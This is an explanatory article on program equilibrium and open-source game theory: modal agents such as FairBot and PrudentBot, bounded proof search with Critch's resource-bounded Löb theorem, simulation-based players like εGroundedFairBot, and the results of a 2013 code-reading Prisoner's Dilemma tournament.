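The calculation is mechanical, so a computer can do it. Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program that works out matches between modal agents and used it to check the paper's results. *Modal combat* also mentions a quick way to evaluate any match, in the same passage that gives the players a halting oracle. These statements are compatible because the oracle is for the players, and a person predicting the match doesn't need it.

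In 2026 A. M. Berns published ModalAgents, a library of Lean proofs about these players. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library covers modal agents with unlimited proof search and has no evaluator for running programs. It therefore contains verified theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot but no working copy of either.

### Players outside the class

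Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so a modal agent must treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they play alike against everyone. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it responds to a changed comment in its opponent's source code. When two modal agents play, some system in the series PA, PA+1 and so on can always prove the result. Barasz and colleagues note that one can easily write other players, as formulas in PA, whose match is undecidable in every system in the series.

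### Why no modal agent is best

Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to defining the "best" agent, whether PrudentBot or another, even within such a well-behaved class. They illustrated each obstacle with a different player.

TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It thus rewards behaviour that PrudentBot penalises. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse. Each therefore does better than the other against some opponent, so neither dominates.

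JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always make the same move. No modal agent can distinguish them or exploit JustBot. But a program outside this class could cooperate with FairBot's exact text and defect against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, and the program defects because JustBot's text is different. A standard of optimality that considers only modal opponents would have to rank JustBot equal to FairBot, although JustBot is exploitable and FairBot is not.

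WaitFairBot is a family of players, one for each number K. In the world table, WaitFairBot with number K plays D at worlds 0 to K against every opponent. After that it plays C as long as its opponent has played C at every world from K onwards. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate mutually with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They only sketch a proof, saying that the full version made their section disproportionately long, but the result can be argued briefly from the table. An agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every world above some number n. WaitFairBot's moves are the same as DefectBot's up to world K. If K is greater than n, the agent therefore defects at world K, and WaitFairBot never starts to cooperate. A FairBot that searches for proofs in the system PA+(K+1) succeeds against WaitFairBot with number K,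 but fails against WaitFairBot with a larger number.

Barasz and colleagues still think that PrudentBot is "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet. They argue that some players ignore their opponents and others respond to predictions about them, but that a TrollBot or a JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. This judgement may well be right, but they had no formal definition of a natural opponent to support it. They also left open whether a wider class of players would remove some of the obstacles. One candidate is a player that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that no player can exploit its opponent. A modal formula cannot express this rule, because the rule refers to all players at once.

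### Predicting a player and building one

Predicting what FairBot does from the table is routine once both players' formulas are known, but a player in a program game receives only its opponent's text. The opponent X_M, for example, runs a program M and cooperates if M stops. If M does stop, PA proves that X_M cooperates with everyone, which makes X_M a modal agent with the same formula as CooperateBot. Anyone who knew this could fill in the table at once, but no program can work it out from the text for every M. The uncomputable part of FairBot's task is therefore getting from the opponent's text to a formula.

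One could avoid that part by having entrants submit formulas instead of programs. An ordinary program could then referee the tournament, and another could enter and make FairBot's move against every opponent, without an oracle or unlimited search. The results about FairBot and PrudentBot would all still hold. But the tournament would exclude CliqueBot and every program whose formula nobody knows, and the purpose of the program game was to read an unfamiliar opponent's code.

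The person filling in the table also assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. They need this assumption to disregard world 0 and conclude that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That conclusion is obvious to an observer, but a player that trusts only what PA proves can't reach it, so PrudentBot needs an extra axiom.

Some people working on these players now prefer to start from programs. The discussion of the post on Kripke frames ended with its author giving up on writing modal agents down directly and planning to begin with an algorithm, then look for a modal description. In the comments on *Is there only one FairBot?*, another reader proposed ordinary programs that call a theorem prover guaranteed to stop and never to confirm a false statement, though it may overlook some true and provable ones. A player built this way would run on a real machine and, if it defected whenever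 the prover failed, would be unexploitable. Whether it would cooperate with its own copy depends on which proofs the prover overlooks.

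## Bounded proof search: what survives when the player must halt

The simplest theorem prover that is guaranteed to stop checks every text up to a fixed length, the proof budget, and then gives up. With such a prover, FairBot becomes an ordinary program:

**Bounded FairBot with budget k plays C if PA has a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent plays C against it, and otherwise it plays D.**

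Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, so the search ends against every opponent, including an X_M whose program M runs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The budget counts symbols rather than lines because, as Critch points out, a three-line proof could contain a line too long for any computer to store.

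Bounded FairBot is unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason as FairBot, but a small budget makes it miss chances to cooperate. With a budget of k = 10 symbols, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about a program is that short. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty for a proof about a program as simple as DefectBot. Bounded FairBot also defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is so complicated that no proof of its cooperation fits the budget. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write cooperative programs that others can check.

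### Why Löb's theorem does not apply directly

The notation □ₖp means "p has a proof of at most k symbols". If p is the sentence "bounded FairBot plays C against its copy", the program's definition gives PA only □ₖp → p, not the □p → p that Löb's theorem needs.

Löb's theorem does not hold with □ₖ in place of □, for any fixed k. The false sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, so PA can prove case by case that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. PA therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most k symbols, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for □ₖ, PA would then prove 0 = 1.

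This trick needs a new and longer proof for each k. PA has no single proof that, for every k, no text of at most k symbols proves 0 = 1, because that would be a proof of PA's own consistency. Critch solves this by requiring one proof that covers all budgets.

### The bounded theorem

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "bounded FairBot with budget k plays C against its copy". Let f be a computable function that gives a maximum proof length for each k. The theorem in Critch's 2016 paper is:

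**Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k greater than k̂.**

How fast f must grow depends on two things. The first is the number of symbols needed to write down k, which is about lg k in binary, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. A million takes 20 binary digits. Adding about lg k symbols to a PA proof that something is true of every number gives a proof that it is true of a particular k.

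The other is the cost of proving that a proof exists. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, PA can also prove that it has one, and Critch writes E(n) for a number of symbols that is always enough for that second proof. The growth condition is that, for any constants c and M, f(k) exceeds M × E(c lg k) once k is large enough. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practice. In that case f only has to grow faster than lg k, and f(k) = k easily does.

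The proof uses another function, g, which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows E(g(k)). In the steps below, a "short" proof has at most g(k) symbols.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a statement ψ(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)".
2. Suppose that ψ(k) does have a short proof. Adding a multiple of lg k symbols, to apply step 1 to this particular k, turns it into a proof of "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)".
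3. PA can also prove that the short proof of ψ(k) exists, using at most E(g(k)) symbols.
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). For large k, its total length is less than f(k).
5. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. So for large k, if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true. By step 1, this is the same as ψ(k), so ψ(k) is true.
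6. PA can carry out this whole argument, which gives it one proof of fixed length that ψ(k) is true for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols. When k is large enough, ψ(k) therefore has a short proof.
7. Steps 5 and 6 together show that p(k) is true for all k above some number k̂.

The statement ψ(k) has no obvious meaning in terms of the game, and Critch and colleagues admit that this makes the proof unsatisfying. They ask whether one could prove Löb's theorem without ψ(k), using a self-referential proof that begins "This proof is a proof of C."

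### Why bounded FairBots cooperate

For bounded FairBot, f(k) is k. A single proof from the program's definition shows, for all k, that if PA has a proof of at most k symbols that the program cooperates with its copy, then the program cooperates. The theorem's assumption therefore holds, so two copies of bounded FairBot play C for every k greater than some k̂.

A single proof of cooperation covers all budgets above k̂, so the proof for a particular k is longer only by the symbols needed to write k. Doubling the budget makes room for k more symbols, while writing the budget takes only one more binary digit. The proof also contains no chain in which a proof about one player must include a proof about the other, and so on, until the total length exceeds any budget. Such a chain is the usual reason for expecting defection.

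This answers Critch's question about whether the surprising cooperation depends on infinite resources. It does not, although the budget must be above k̂.

### Players with different texts and budgets

Two bounded FairBots may have different budgets, m and n, as well as different texts. The player with budget m needs a proof about a program whose text contains the number n, and if n is enormous, writing it down could take more than m symbols. Critch solves this by letting a player's budget increase with the length of its opponent's text.

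Let G be an increasing function and L the length of the opponent's text. A player with budget k is G-fair if PA proves that the player cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation with it has a proof of at most k + G(L) symbols. Critch proved that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair players cooperate with each other when both budgets exceed some number r. The programs need not be similar or have the same author.

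The condition on G uses a function f that grows faster than any multiple of E(c lg k), for every constant c, but slower than k. G(L) must be greater than 6f(2ᴸ) for every length L. If E(n) is proportional to n, we can choose f(k) = (lg k)², so any increasing G with G(L) greater than 6L² is enough. For an opponent whose text is 1,000 symbols long, this adds a little over six million symbols to the budget.

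G-fairness requires a player to cooperate in certain cases but never requires it to defect. CooperateBot is therefore G-fair, even though anyone can exploit it. CliqueBot is not G-fair, because it ignores proofs and compares texts. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) presents both the bounded theorem and the cooperation theorem. It gives theorem provers and formal verification software as examples of systems that the bounded theorem covers.

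The players can also randomise. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, that is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

### How large the budget must be

Critch's theorem shows that k̂ exists but gives no value for it. The value depends on the proof system and on how PA encodes texts as numbers. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the budget of 10¹⁰⁰ in Critch's example is enough.

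Critch and colleagues assumed that E(n) is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved, for a specific proof system, that E(n) is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This bound is much weaker, but the argument still works because k eventually outgrows even (lg k)¹⁶. If we ignore all constants, this happens at about k = 3 × 10³². That figure only indicates when this proof starts to work, and two bounded FairBots may well cooperate with much smaller budgets.

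Other results hold for every proof budget k because they depend only on PA proving nothing false. For example, bounded FairBot always defects against DefectBot, since PA has no proof of any length that DefectBot cooperates.

### Do all the 2014 theorems have bounded versions?

When Barasz and colleagues replaced programs with formulas, they wrote that one could build algorithmic versions of all their agents and that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold". In 2016 Critch also thought the other agents would inevitably have bounded counterparts. By 2022, however, he and his co-authors called the idea "a highly promising line of investigation" but doubted that existing results in logic were enough to prove it for every modal agent.

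Their doubts came from matches between simple bounded players that they could not work out. Several of these matches involve CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection":

**CUPOD with budget k plays D if PA has a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent plays D against it, and otherwise it plays C.**

CUPOD is bounded FairBot with the two actions exchanged. It never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects. But opponents can exploit it if the proof of their defection is too long for its budget. With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot and gets 0. For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks like the friendlier of the two programs. The proof is the same as for two bounded FairBots, with D in place of C.

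Critch and colleagues conjectured that when bounded FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Symmetry suggests this but does not prove it. The two programs are mirror images, so one would expect them to take opposite actions, and since FairBot is unexploitable, it cannot be the one that cooperates. However, exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. A statement about cooperation might have a proof that just fits the budget, while the shortest proof of the mirrored statement is slightly too long.

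### A proof system that treats the actions alike

Duclaux and colleagues repaired this argument by choosing a proof system to suit it. Their system, S, consists of PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. S includes this axiom in both orders. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

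Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof in S gives another proof of the same length, because the axioms of PA don't contain these symbols and the exchange turns the extra axiom into its other version. But a proof refers to a program by a code number, and an ordinary numeral contains no action symbol to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a name that includes the action symbols, so that exchanging them turns the program's name into the name of its mirror image.

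It follows that replacing both players with their mirror images reverses both of their actions. Suppose bounded FairBot plays a and CUPOD plays b. After the replacement, CUPOD is in FairBot's place and plays the opposite of a. This is the same match with the seats swapped, so CUPOD still plays b. So b is the opposite of a, and the result is (C, D) or (D, C), with FairBot's action first. FairBot is unexploitable, which rules out (C, D). Therefore, at every budget, bounded FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

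CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects. Each player is searching for a proof of the other's move, but neither move has a proof of at most k symbols. The table of worlds gives the same result for versions of the two players with unlimited search. At world 0 FairBot plays C and CUPOD plays D, and from world 1 on they play the reverse.

Duclaux and colleagues' paper is a preprint, but a computer has checked its proofs in Lean. The result covers only S, whereas Critch and colleagues left the choice of proof system open. In a version of PA that always encodes C as 0 and D as 1, the original objection to the symmetry argument would still apply.

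### DIMCID always defects

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper about a player called DIMCID. This player defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues asked readers to work out what DIMCID does against CooperateBot, marked the exercise as easy, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

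For large k, DIMCID defects against every program. Let p be "DIMCID defects against X" and q be "X defects against DIMCID". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". Adding a few symbols to a proof of p gives a proof of "p or q". So if p has a proof slightly shorter than the budget, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is therefore true for all large k. None of these steps depends on whether q is true, so the result holds for every X.

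The mistake is easy to make because "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" sounds like a claim about how the opponent would react. In logic, though, the sentence is true whenever "I cooperate" is false. Critch and colleagues had used the same theorem to show that DIMCID defects against its own copy and against CUPOD, but did not notice that it gives the same result against every opponent. The correction also settled DIMCID's match against bounded FairBot, which they had left open. Since DIMCID defects, no proof of its cooperation exists, so bounded FairBot defects too.

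### Why a failed search can be hard to certify

The bounded Löb theorem applies when a proof makes its own conclusion true. It doesn't help when a player's action depends on another player *not* finding a proof. In that case, FairBot needs a proof that the other player's search fails. Such a proof always exists, since it can list every text of at most k symbols and check that none is the proof in question. But there are so many of these texts that the list is far longer than k symbols.

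A shorter proof may exist, but it won't always fit the same budget. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it plays D against its own copy. If it finds one, it plays C, and otherwise it plays D.

If the search succeeded, AntiBot would play C, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails, and AntiBot plays D. The sentence "AntiBot plays D against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols. So some failed searches have no proof, within the same budget, of both their failure and the resulting action. Otherwise, AntiBot would find a proof that it plays D. The sentence is similar to Gödel's unprovable sentence, except that it does have a proof, which is longer than k symbols.

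### Matches that depend on an open question

AntiBot shows that some failed searches have no certificate within the budget, but it doesn't settle which ones. Duclaux and colleagues wrote CupodTrollBot to cooperate with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's, and it defects only if it finds one. The search fails against bounded FairBot at every budget, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBot also cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will, which means proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

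Anything follows from a contradiction, so if S had a proof of a contradiction in about k symbols, it would also have a proof of about k symbols that FairBot is CUPOD. Proving that CupodTrollBot finds no such proof would therefore also prove that S has no proof of a contradiction in about k symbols. So FairBot can cooperate only if S can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction of about that length.

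For any particular n, S can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because this requires only a finite check. It is harder to determine how long that proof must be. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least nᵋ symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0, which still allows a proof much shorter than n symbols. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols always exists, a question they call the bounded consistency problem.

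The table lists what bounded FairBot does in S against the opponents discussed so far.

| Opponent | FairBot, opponent | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D, D | every k |
| CooperateBot | C, C | all large k |
| Its own copy | C, C | all large k |
| CUPOD | D, C | every k |
| DIMCID | D, D | all large k |
| CupodTrollBot | C, C if a proof of its cooperation fits the budget, otherwise D, C | undecided |

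Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against its own copy, and settled 69 of them for large k. One of the nine undecided matches is between CUPOD and CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues had ruled out only the result in which CUPOD exploits CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues showed which proof searches would have to succeed for each of the other three results, but could not determine which searches do succeed.

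Bounded players may also behave differently from unlimited ones in the match with CupodTrollBot. If CupodTrollBot and FairBot could search proofs of any length, FairBot would have to prove that S is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so FairBot would defect. The bounded players need only a proof that S has no proof of a contradiction up to a certain length. If that proof fits the budget, bounded FairBot cooperates.

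### A bounded PrudentBot

PrudentBot checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot, and even when the opponent is as simple as FairBot, this requires a proof that a search failed. Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Their version would look for two proofs of at most k symbols, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

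Duclaux and colleagues wrote this program and worked out its matches in S. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. Against bounded FairBot or a copy of itself, both players cooperate if the certificate fits the budget and defect otherwise, so nobody knows whether the program does what PrudentBot was designed to do. Mutual defection would match the result for the unlimited PrudentBot with both searches in PA.

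The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this by using the stronger system PA+1 for its test against DefectBot. A bounded program could also use PA for one search and PA+1 for the other, and a short argument suggests that this is enough. Duclaux and colleagues write that bounded players cannot move to a stronger system and can only have a larger budget, which is true in their framework, where every program searches for proofs in S.

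Since PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, it also proves that bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot, whatever FairBot's budget. One proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k symbols. PrudentBot's test therefore succeeds for all large k, and PA can prove that it does. PrudentBot then only has to find a PA proof that FairBot cooperates, and the bounded Löb theorem leads to mutual cooperation as it does for two bounded FairBots. The same reasoning applies when PrudentBot meets its own copy. PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot because, if everything PA+1 proves is true, PA+1 cannot prove that CooperateBot defects.

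If this argument is right, the 2014 theorem about PrudentBot has a bounded version, provided that "the right parameters" include the axioms as well as the budget. But the extra axiom only helps with failed searches in PA. Against an opponent whose defection depends on a failed search in PA+1, PrudentBot would need PA+2, and so on. Barasz and colleagues' claim about *all* their theorems would require a general method for choosing the axioms and budgets in any match. The main missing piece, which Critch and colleagues list as an open problem, is a bounded counterpart of the logic GL that tracks how long each proof must be. They hope to use it to extend the 2014 computer program to report the budget each player needs as well as the result of the match.

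## From computable to affordable: search costs and simulation

Bounded FairBot halts against every opponent, but no real machine could run it as written. The code that Critch and colleagues print searches for a proof by trying all texts in alphabetical order. If proofs use an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, texts of exactly 50 characters. A machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need 10⁸² seconds, more than 10⁶⁴ times the age of the universe. Each extra character multiplies the work by 100, so a machine a million times faster could search texts only three characters longer in the same time.

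Useful proofs are also much longer than 50 characters. In S, the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to name both programs. With a budget of a billion symbols, the number of texts to check would have about two billion digits.

A successful search can stop early, but bounded FairBot may defect only after it has checked every text. In practice, it would therefore never finish a game against DefectBot, even though DefectBot's behaviour is obvious. Duclaux and colleagues note that such a search is finite but "computationally impractical". They determine the outcome of each match by proving how the programs behave, without running them.

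### Guided search

In practice, Coq and HOL, proof systems like Lean, use heuristics to try promising steps first instead of searching for proofs in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for players that search this way. In their extreme example, the search first tries the proof that bounded FairBot cooperates with its copy, so both copies verify it and cooperate within a fraction of a second. The bounded Löb theorem does not depend on search order, so moving the proof to the front changes only the running time.

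Finding a proof is harder than checking one, but machines can now do much of this work. Duclaux and colleagues cite several systems trained to write proofs in Lean, including one that Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026 as reaching the level of mathematical olympiads, which are competitions for school students. Duclaux and colleagues chose the definitions, statements and overall structure of their own Lean library, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents. The library took about two months and has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Some 96,000 of those lines go into a single result, the polynomial bound on the effort needed to prove that a proof exists.

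A blind search could not have produced even one page of this library. But the library does not contain the proofs that bounded FairBot looks for, because those must be written *in* S and the library's theorems are *about* S. For example, Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that a suitable proof exists for FairBot's match against CooperateBot, but their argument gives neither the text of the proof nor its length.

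One could build a player that accepts Lean proofs and uses a language model to search for them. The player would have to find a proof about an unfamiliar opponent in the time allowed for one game, whereas the agents worked for weeks on a small set of short programs. The opponent might also be much harder to analyse. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible.

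### When a guided search gives up

The one advantage of blind search is that its failure shows there is no proof within the budget. A guided search that stops after an hour without finding a proof might have found one with another minute or a different heuristic.

A guided player is still unexploitable, but it may not cooperate with its copy. The bounded Löb theorem applies to bounded FairBot because that program is certain to cooperate if a proof fits its budget. A guided player may miss that proof, and it is guaranteed to cooperate only if its heuristic finds one. An opponent that needs to prove the player will cooperate must therefore prove that the heuristic will succeed.

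Proving that the heuristic will produce a particular text may be easy if the heuristic is a short list of rules. If it is a neural network with billions of parameters, the only obvious way is to write out its whole calculation, and the opponent's search then has to find this enormous proof. If the opponent also uses a neural network, the first player has the same problem. Critch's theorem about cooperation between different programs doesn't help, because it requires PA to prove that each player responds to every proof below a certain length.

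One remedy is to run the guided search for a fixed time and then fall back on the blind search. This player makes the same move as bounded FairBot against every opponent, and PA can prove what the theorem requires without any assumptions about the heuristic. The player cooperates quickly when the heuristic works, but it has to complete the blind search before defecting, so on a real machine it would never defect.

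Another approach is to try a fixed list of proof templates first, as in Critch and colleagues' example. An opponent can then establish from the code that the player will try these templates, however obscure the rest of its search is. But the programmers need to have chosen suitable templates in advance, which partly brings back the problem with CliqueBot. Agreeing on a form of proof still lets the programs differ more than agreeing on a text would. Critch and colleagues leave two open problems, which are to write a bounded FairBot with heuristic search that cooperates with its copy on an ordinary computer, and then to find out how far the two programs can differ. They conjecture that such a FairBot can be written.

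### Running the opponent with a chance of stopping

A simulator needs no proofs, and in 2019 Oesterheld proposed one that avoids endless mutual simulation by sometimes cooperating without looking. Oesterheld later gave its rule as follows:

**εGroundedFairBot plays C with probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program on εGroundedFairBot's own code and copies the result.**

Here ε is a small positive number that the programmer chooses. When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on, until one of the calls cooperates at random. The call that started it copies this C, and so does every call before that, so both players cooperate with probability 1. The chain reaches a second call with probability 1 − ε, a third with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. Counting the first, the expected number of calls is therefore

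1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.1 this is 10 calls, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 1 in 38,000.

Cooper and colleagues compare the chain of calls to a repeated game. The program cooperates in the first round, which is the innermost call, and copies its opponent's last move in each later round. Cooperation doesn't unravel from the last round, because a program cannot detect whether it is playing the real game or running inside another program's simulation.

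The price of this method is that εGroundedFairBot, unlike FairBot, is exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and then gets 0 instead of 1, so its average payoff is 1 − ε. DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and otherwise 1, an average of 1 + 2ε. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of calls:

| ε | Expected calls against its copy | Its payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
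|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Two copies are in equilibrium if ε is at most ½. Suppose Column submits εGroundedFairBot and Row submits a program that cooperates with it with probability c. Column's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets 2 if Column cooperates, plus 1 if Row defects, so Row's average payoff is

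2(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

If ε is less than ½, Row's expected payoff is highest when c = 1, where it is 2. If ε is more than ½, Row does better by always defecting. Oesterheld gives a limit of ⅔ instead of ½ because his payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector.

εGroundedFairBot also loses bounded FairBot's guarantee of halting. Against an opponent that runs forever, it stops only if it happens to cooperate at random.

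### One simulation may not be enough

A proof that an opponent cooperates covers all of its random choices, but a simulation only samples them. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2. If Player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and Player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything.

Suppose Player 1's program runs Player 2's program once and sends the money if that run returns $4. Player 2 could submit a program that is greedy with probability g. Player 2 then receives the money with probability 1 − g and, having received it, makes 2 + 4g dollars on average, so the expected total is (1 − g)(2 + 4g). With g = ¼ this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always being fair. If Player 1's program runs Player 2's program twice and requires a fair result both times, the expected total becomes (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is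 never more than $2. Repeated sampling is easy here because Player 2's program can play fair without running anything. When both programs simulate each other, every extra sample adds another branch of calls.

### Three or more players

Extra branches are also the problem with more than two players. If three copies of εGroundedFairBot each ran both of the others, each call would lead to 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. This is more than one when ε is below ½, so the calls would multiply instead of dying out. The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* makes the same point.

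Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on versions of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. The count is lower in every simulation, so the nesting must end. The results form a history of earlier rounds. The program's rule can use this whole history, whereas εGroundedFairBot uses only the last move.

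These programs halt with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite when ε is below ½. Each additional round at least doubles the number of simulations, while the chance of reaching that round is multiplied by 1 − ε. Most of the simulations are duplicates, however, because n players require only n different simulations per round. If the programs store and reuse their results, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the rule for choosing an action is fast to compute.

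With shared random numbers, simulation can sustain almost all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. In equilibrium, the players can get any average payoffs they could reach by coordinating their actions, provided that each player gets more than the others could limit it to.

Without shared random numbers, players cannot reach some of these outcomes. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9.

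Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability ¾, based on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations another program runs. Each of the other two programs then sees it defect with probability at most ¾. These two make their random choices separately, so they both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of games. The first pirate gets 9 in those games and an average of 13 in the rest. That averages 10.75 overall, more than the 10 it would get from cooperating. Punishing the pirate by defecting doesn't work either.

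Cooper and colleagues prove that better-designed simulations cannot solve this problem. Without shared random numbers, programs that only run one another and never inspect the code cannot achieve full cooperation between the pirates, as long as they don't punish an opponent by not halting.

The problem disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this form, as the formula for Row's payoff showed. Simulation can therefore sustain any outcome in which the players choose their actions independently and each receives an average payoff of more than 1.

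### Do simulators and provers cooperate?

Oesterheld asked whether players that use different methods would cooperate. FairBot cooperates with εGroundedFairBot by the same argument from Löb's theorem as it does with a plain simulator. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem. It only has to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too, and this follows because εGroundedFairBot either cooperates at random or copies CIMCIC's move.

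PrudentBot's test has to be less strict, because εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and exploits εGroundedFairBot with probability ε. With a suitable θ, any two of these four players cooperate and are in equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all four, and Oesterheld notes that they defect against CliqueBot.

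These results don't account for running time. εGroundedFairBot usually has to run its opponent's program, which makes it at least as slow as that program. Against a bounded FairBot with a blind search, for example, it would have to wait for that search to finish.

### Which method is cheaper?

According to Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld argued in 2019 that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues accept that a blind search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but reply that verification can be faster if the search first tries statements that cut short the players' reasoning about each other's reasoning. If the right proof comes first, each player has to check only that proof, while two copies of εGroundedFairBot with ε = 0.01 need about 100 calls each. Cooper and colleagues later still described simulation as more practical.

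The choice between proof and simulation depends mostly on how familiar the opponent is. If the programmers know its design and have a proof ready, checking the proof is fast and leaves no chance of exploitation. For an unfamiliar opponent, simulation requires only a program that can be run, while nobody can predict how long finding a proof will take. At present, this favours simulation. Critch and colleagues only conjectured that their fast version would work on an ordinary computer, and the 2026 results still come from theorems about the players.

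*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to find a method that needs less computation than both. The first idea was to run the opponent once against CooperateBot and cooperate if the opponent did. This avoids nested calls, but an opponent can recognise players that ignore its code, cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. The post concludes that an opponent can detect any test of this kind.

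The post also describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for at most one second, copies the result, and defects if there is none. It therefore defects against some cooperative opponents, as a bounded FairBot does when its budget is too small.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament for programs that could read each other's code, and published the results in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Each entrant submitted a function in Scheme, a programming language that makes it easy to run code supplied as data. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each function played every other entry once. To remove any reason to stall, a function that crashed or ran out of time was meant to get the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The program with the highest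 total won half a bitcoin.

There were 21 entries. The winner, by Margaret Sy, scored 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponents' code and played at random, and Sy's program favoured defection.

Luck had a large effect on these scores. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader therefore ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the results. Sy's program came third with 34.95, behind entries by Quinn (37.08) and selbram (36.15), and the original runner-up fell to seventh.

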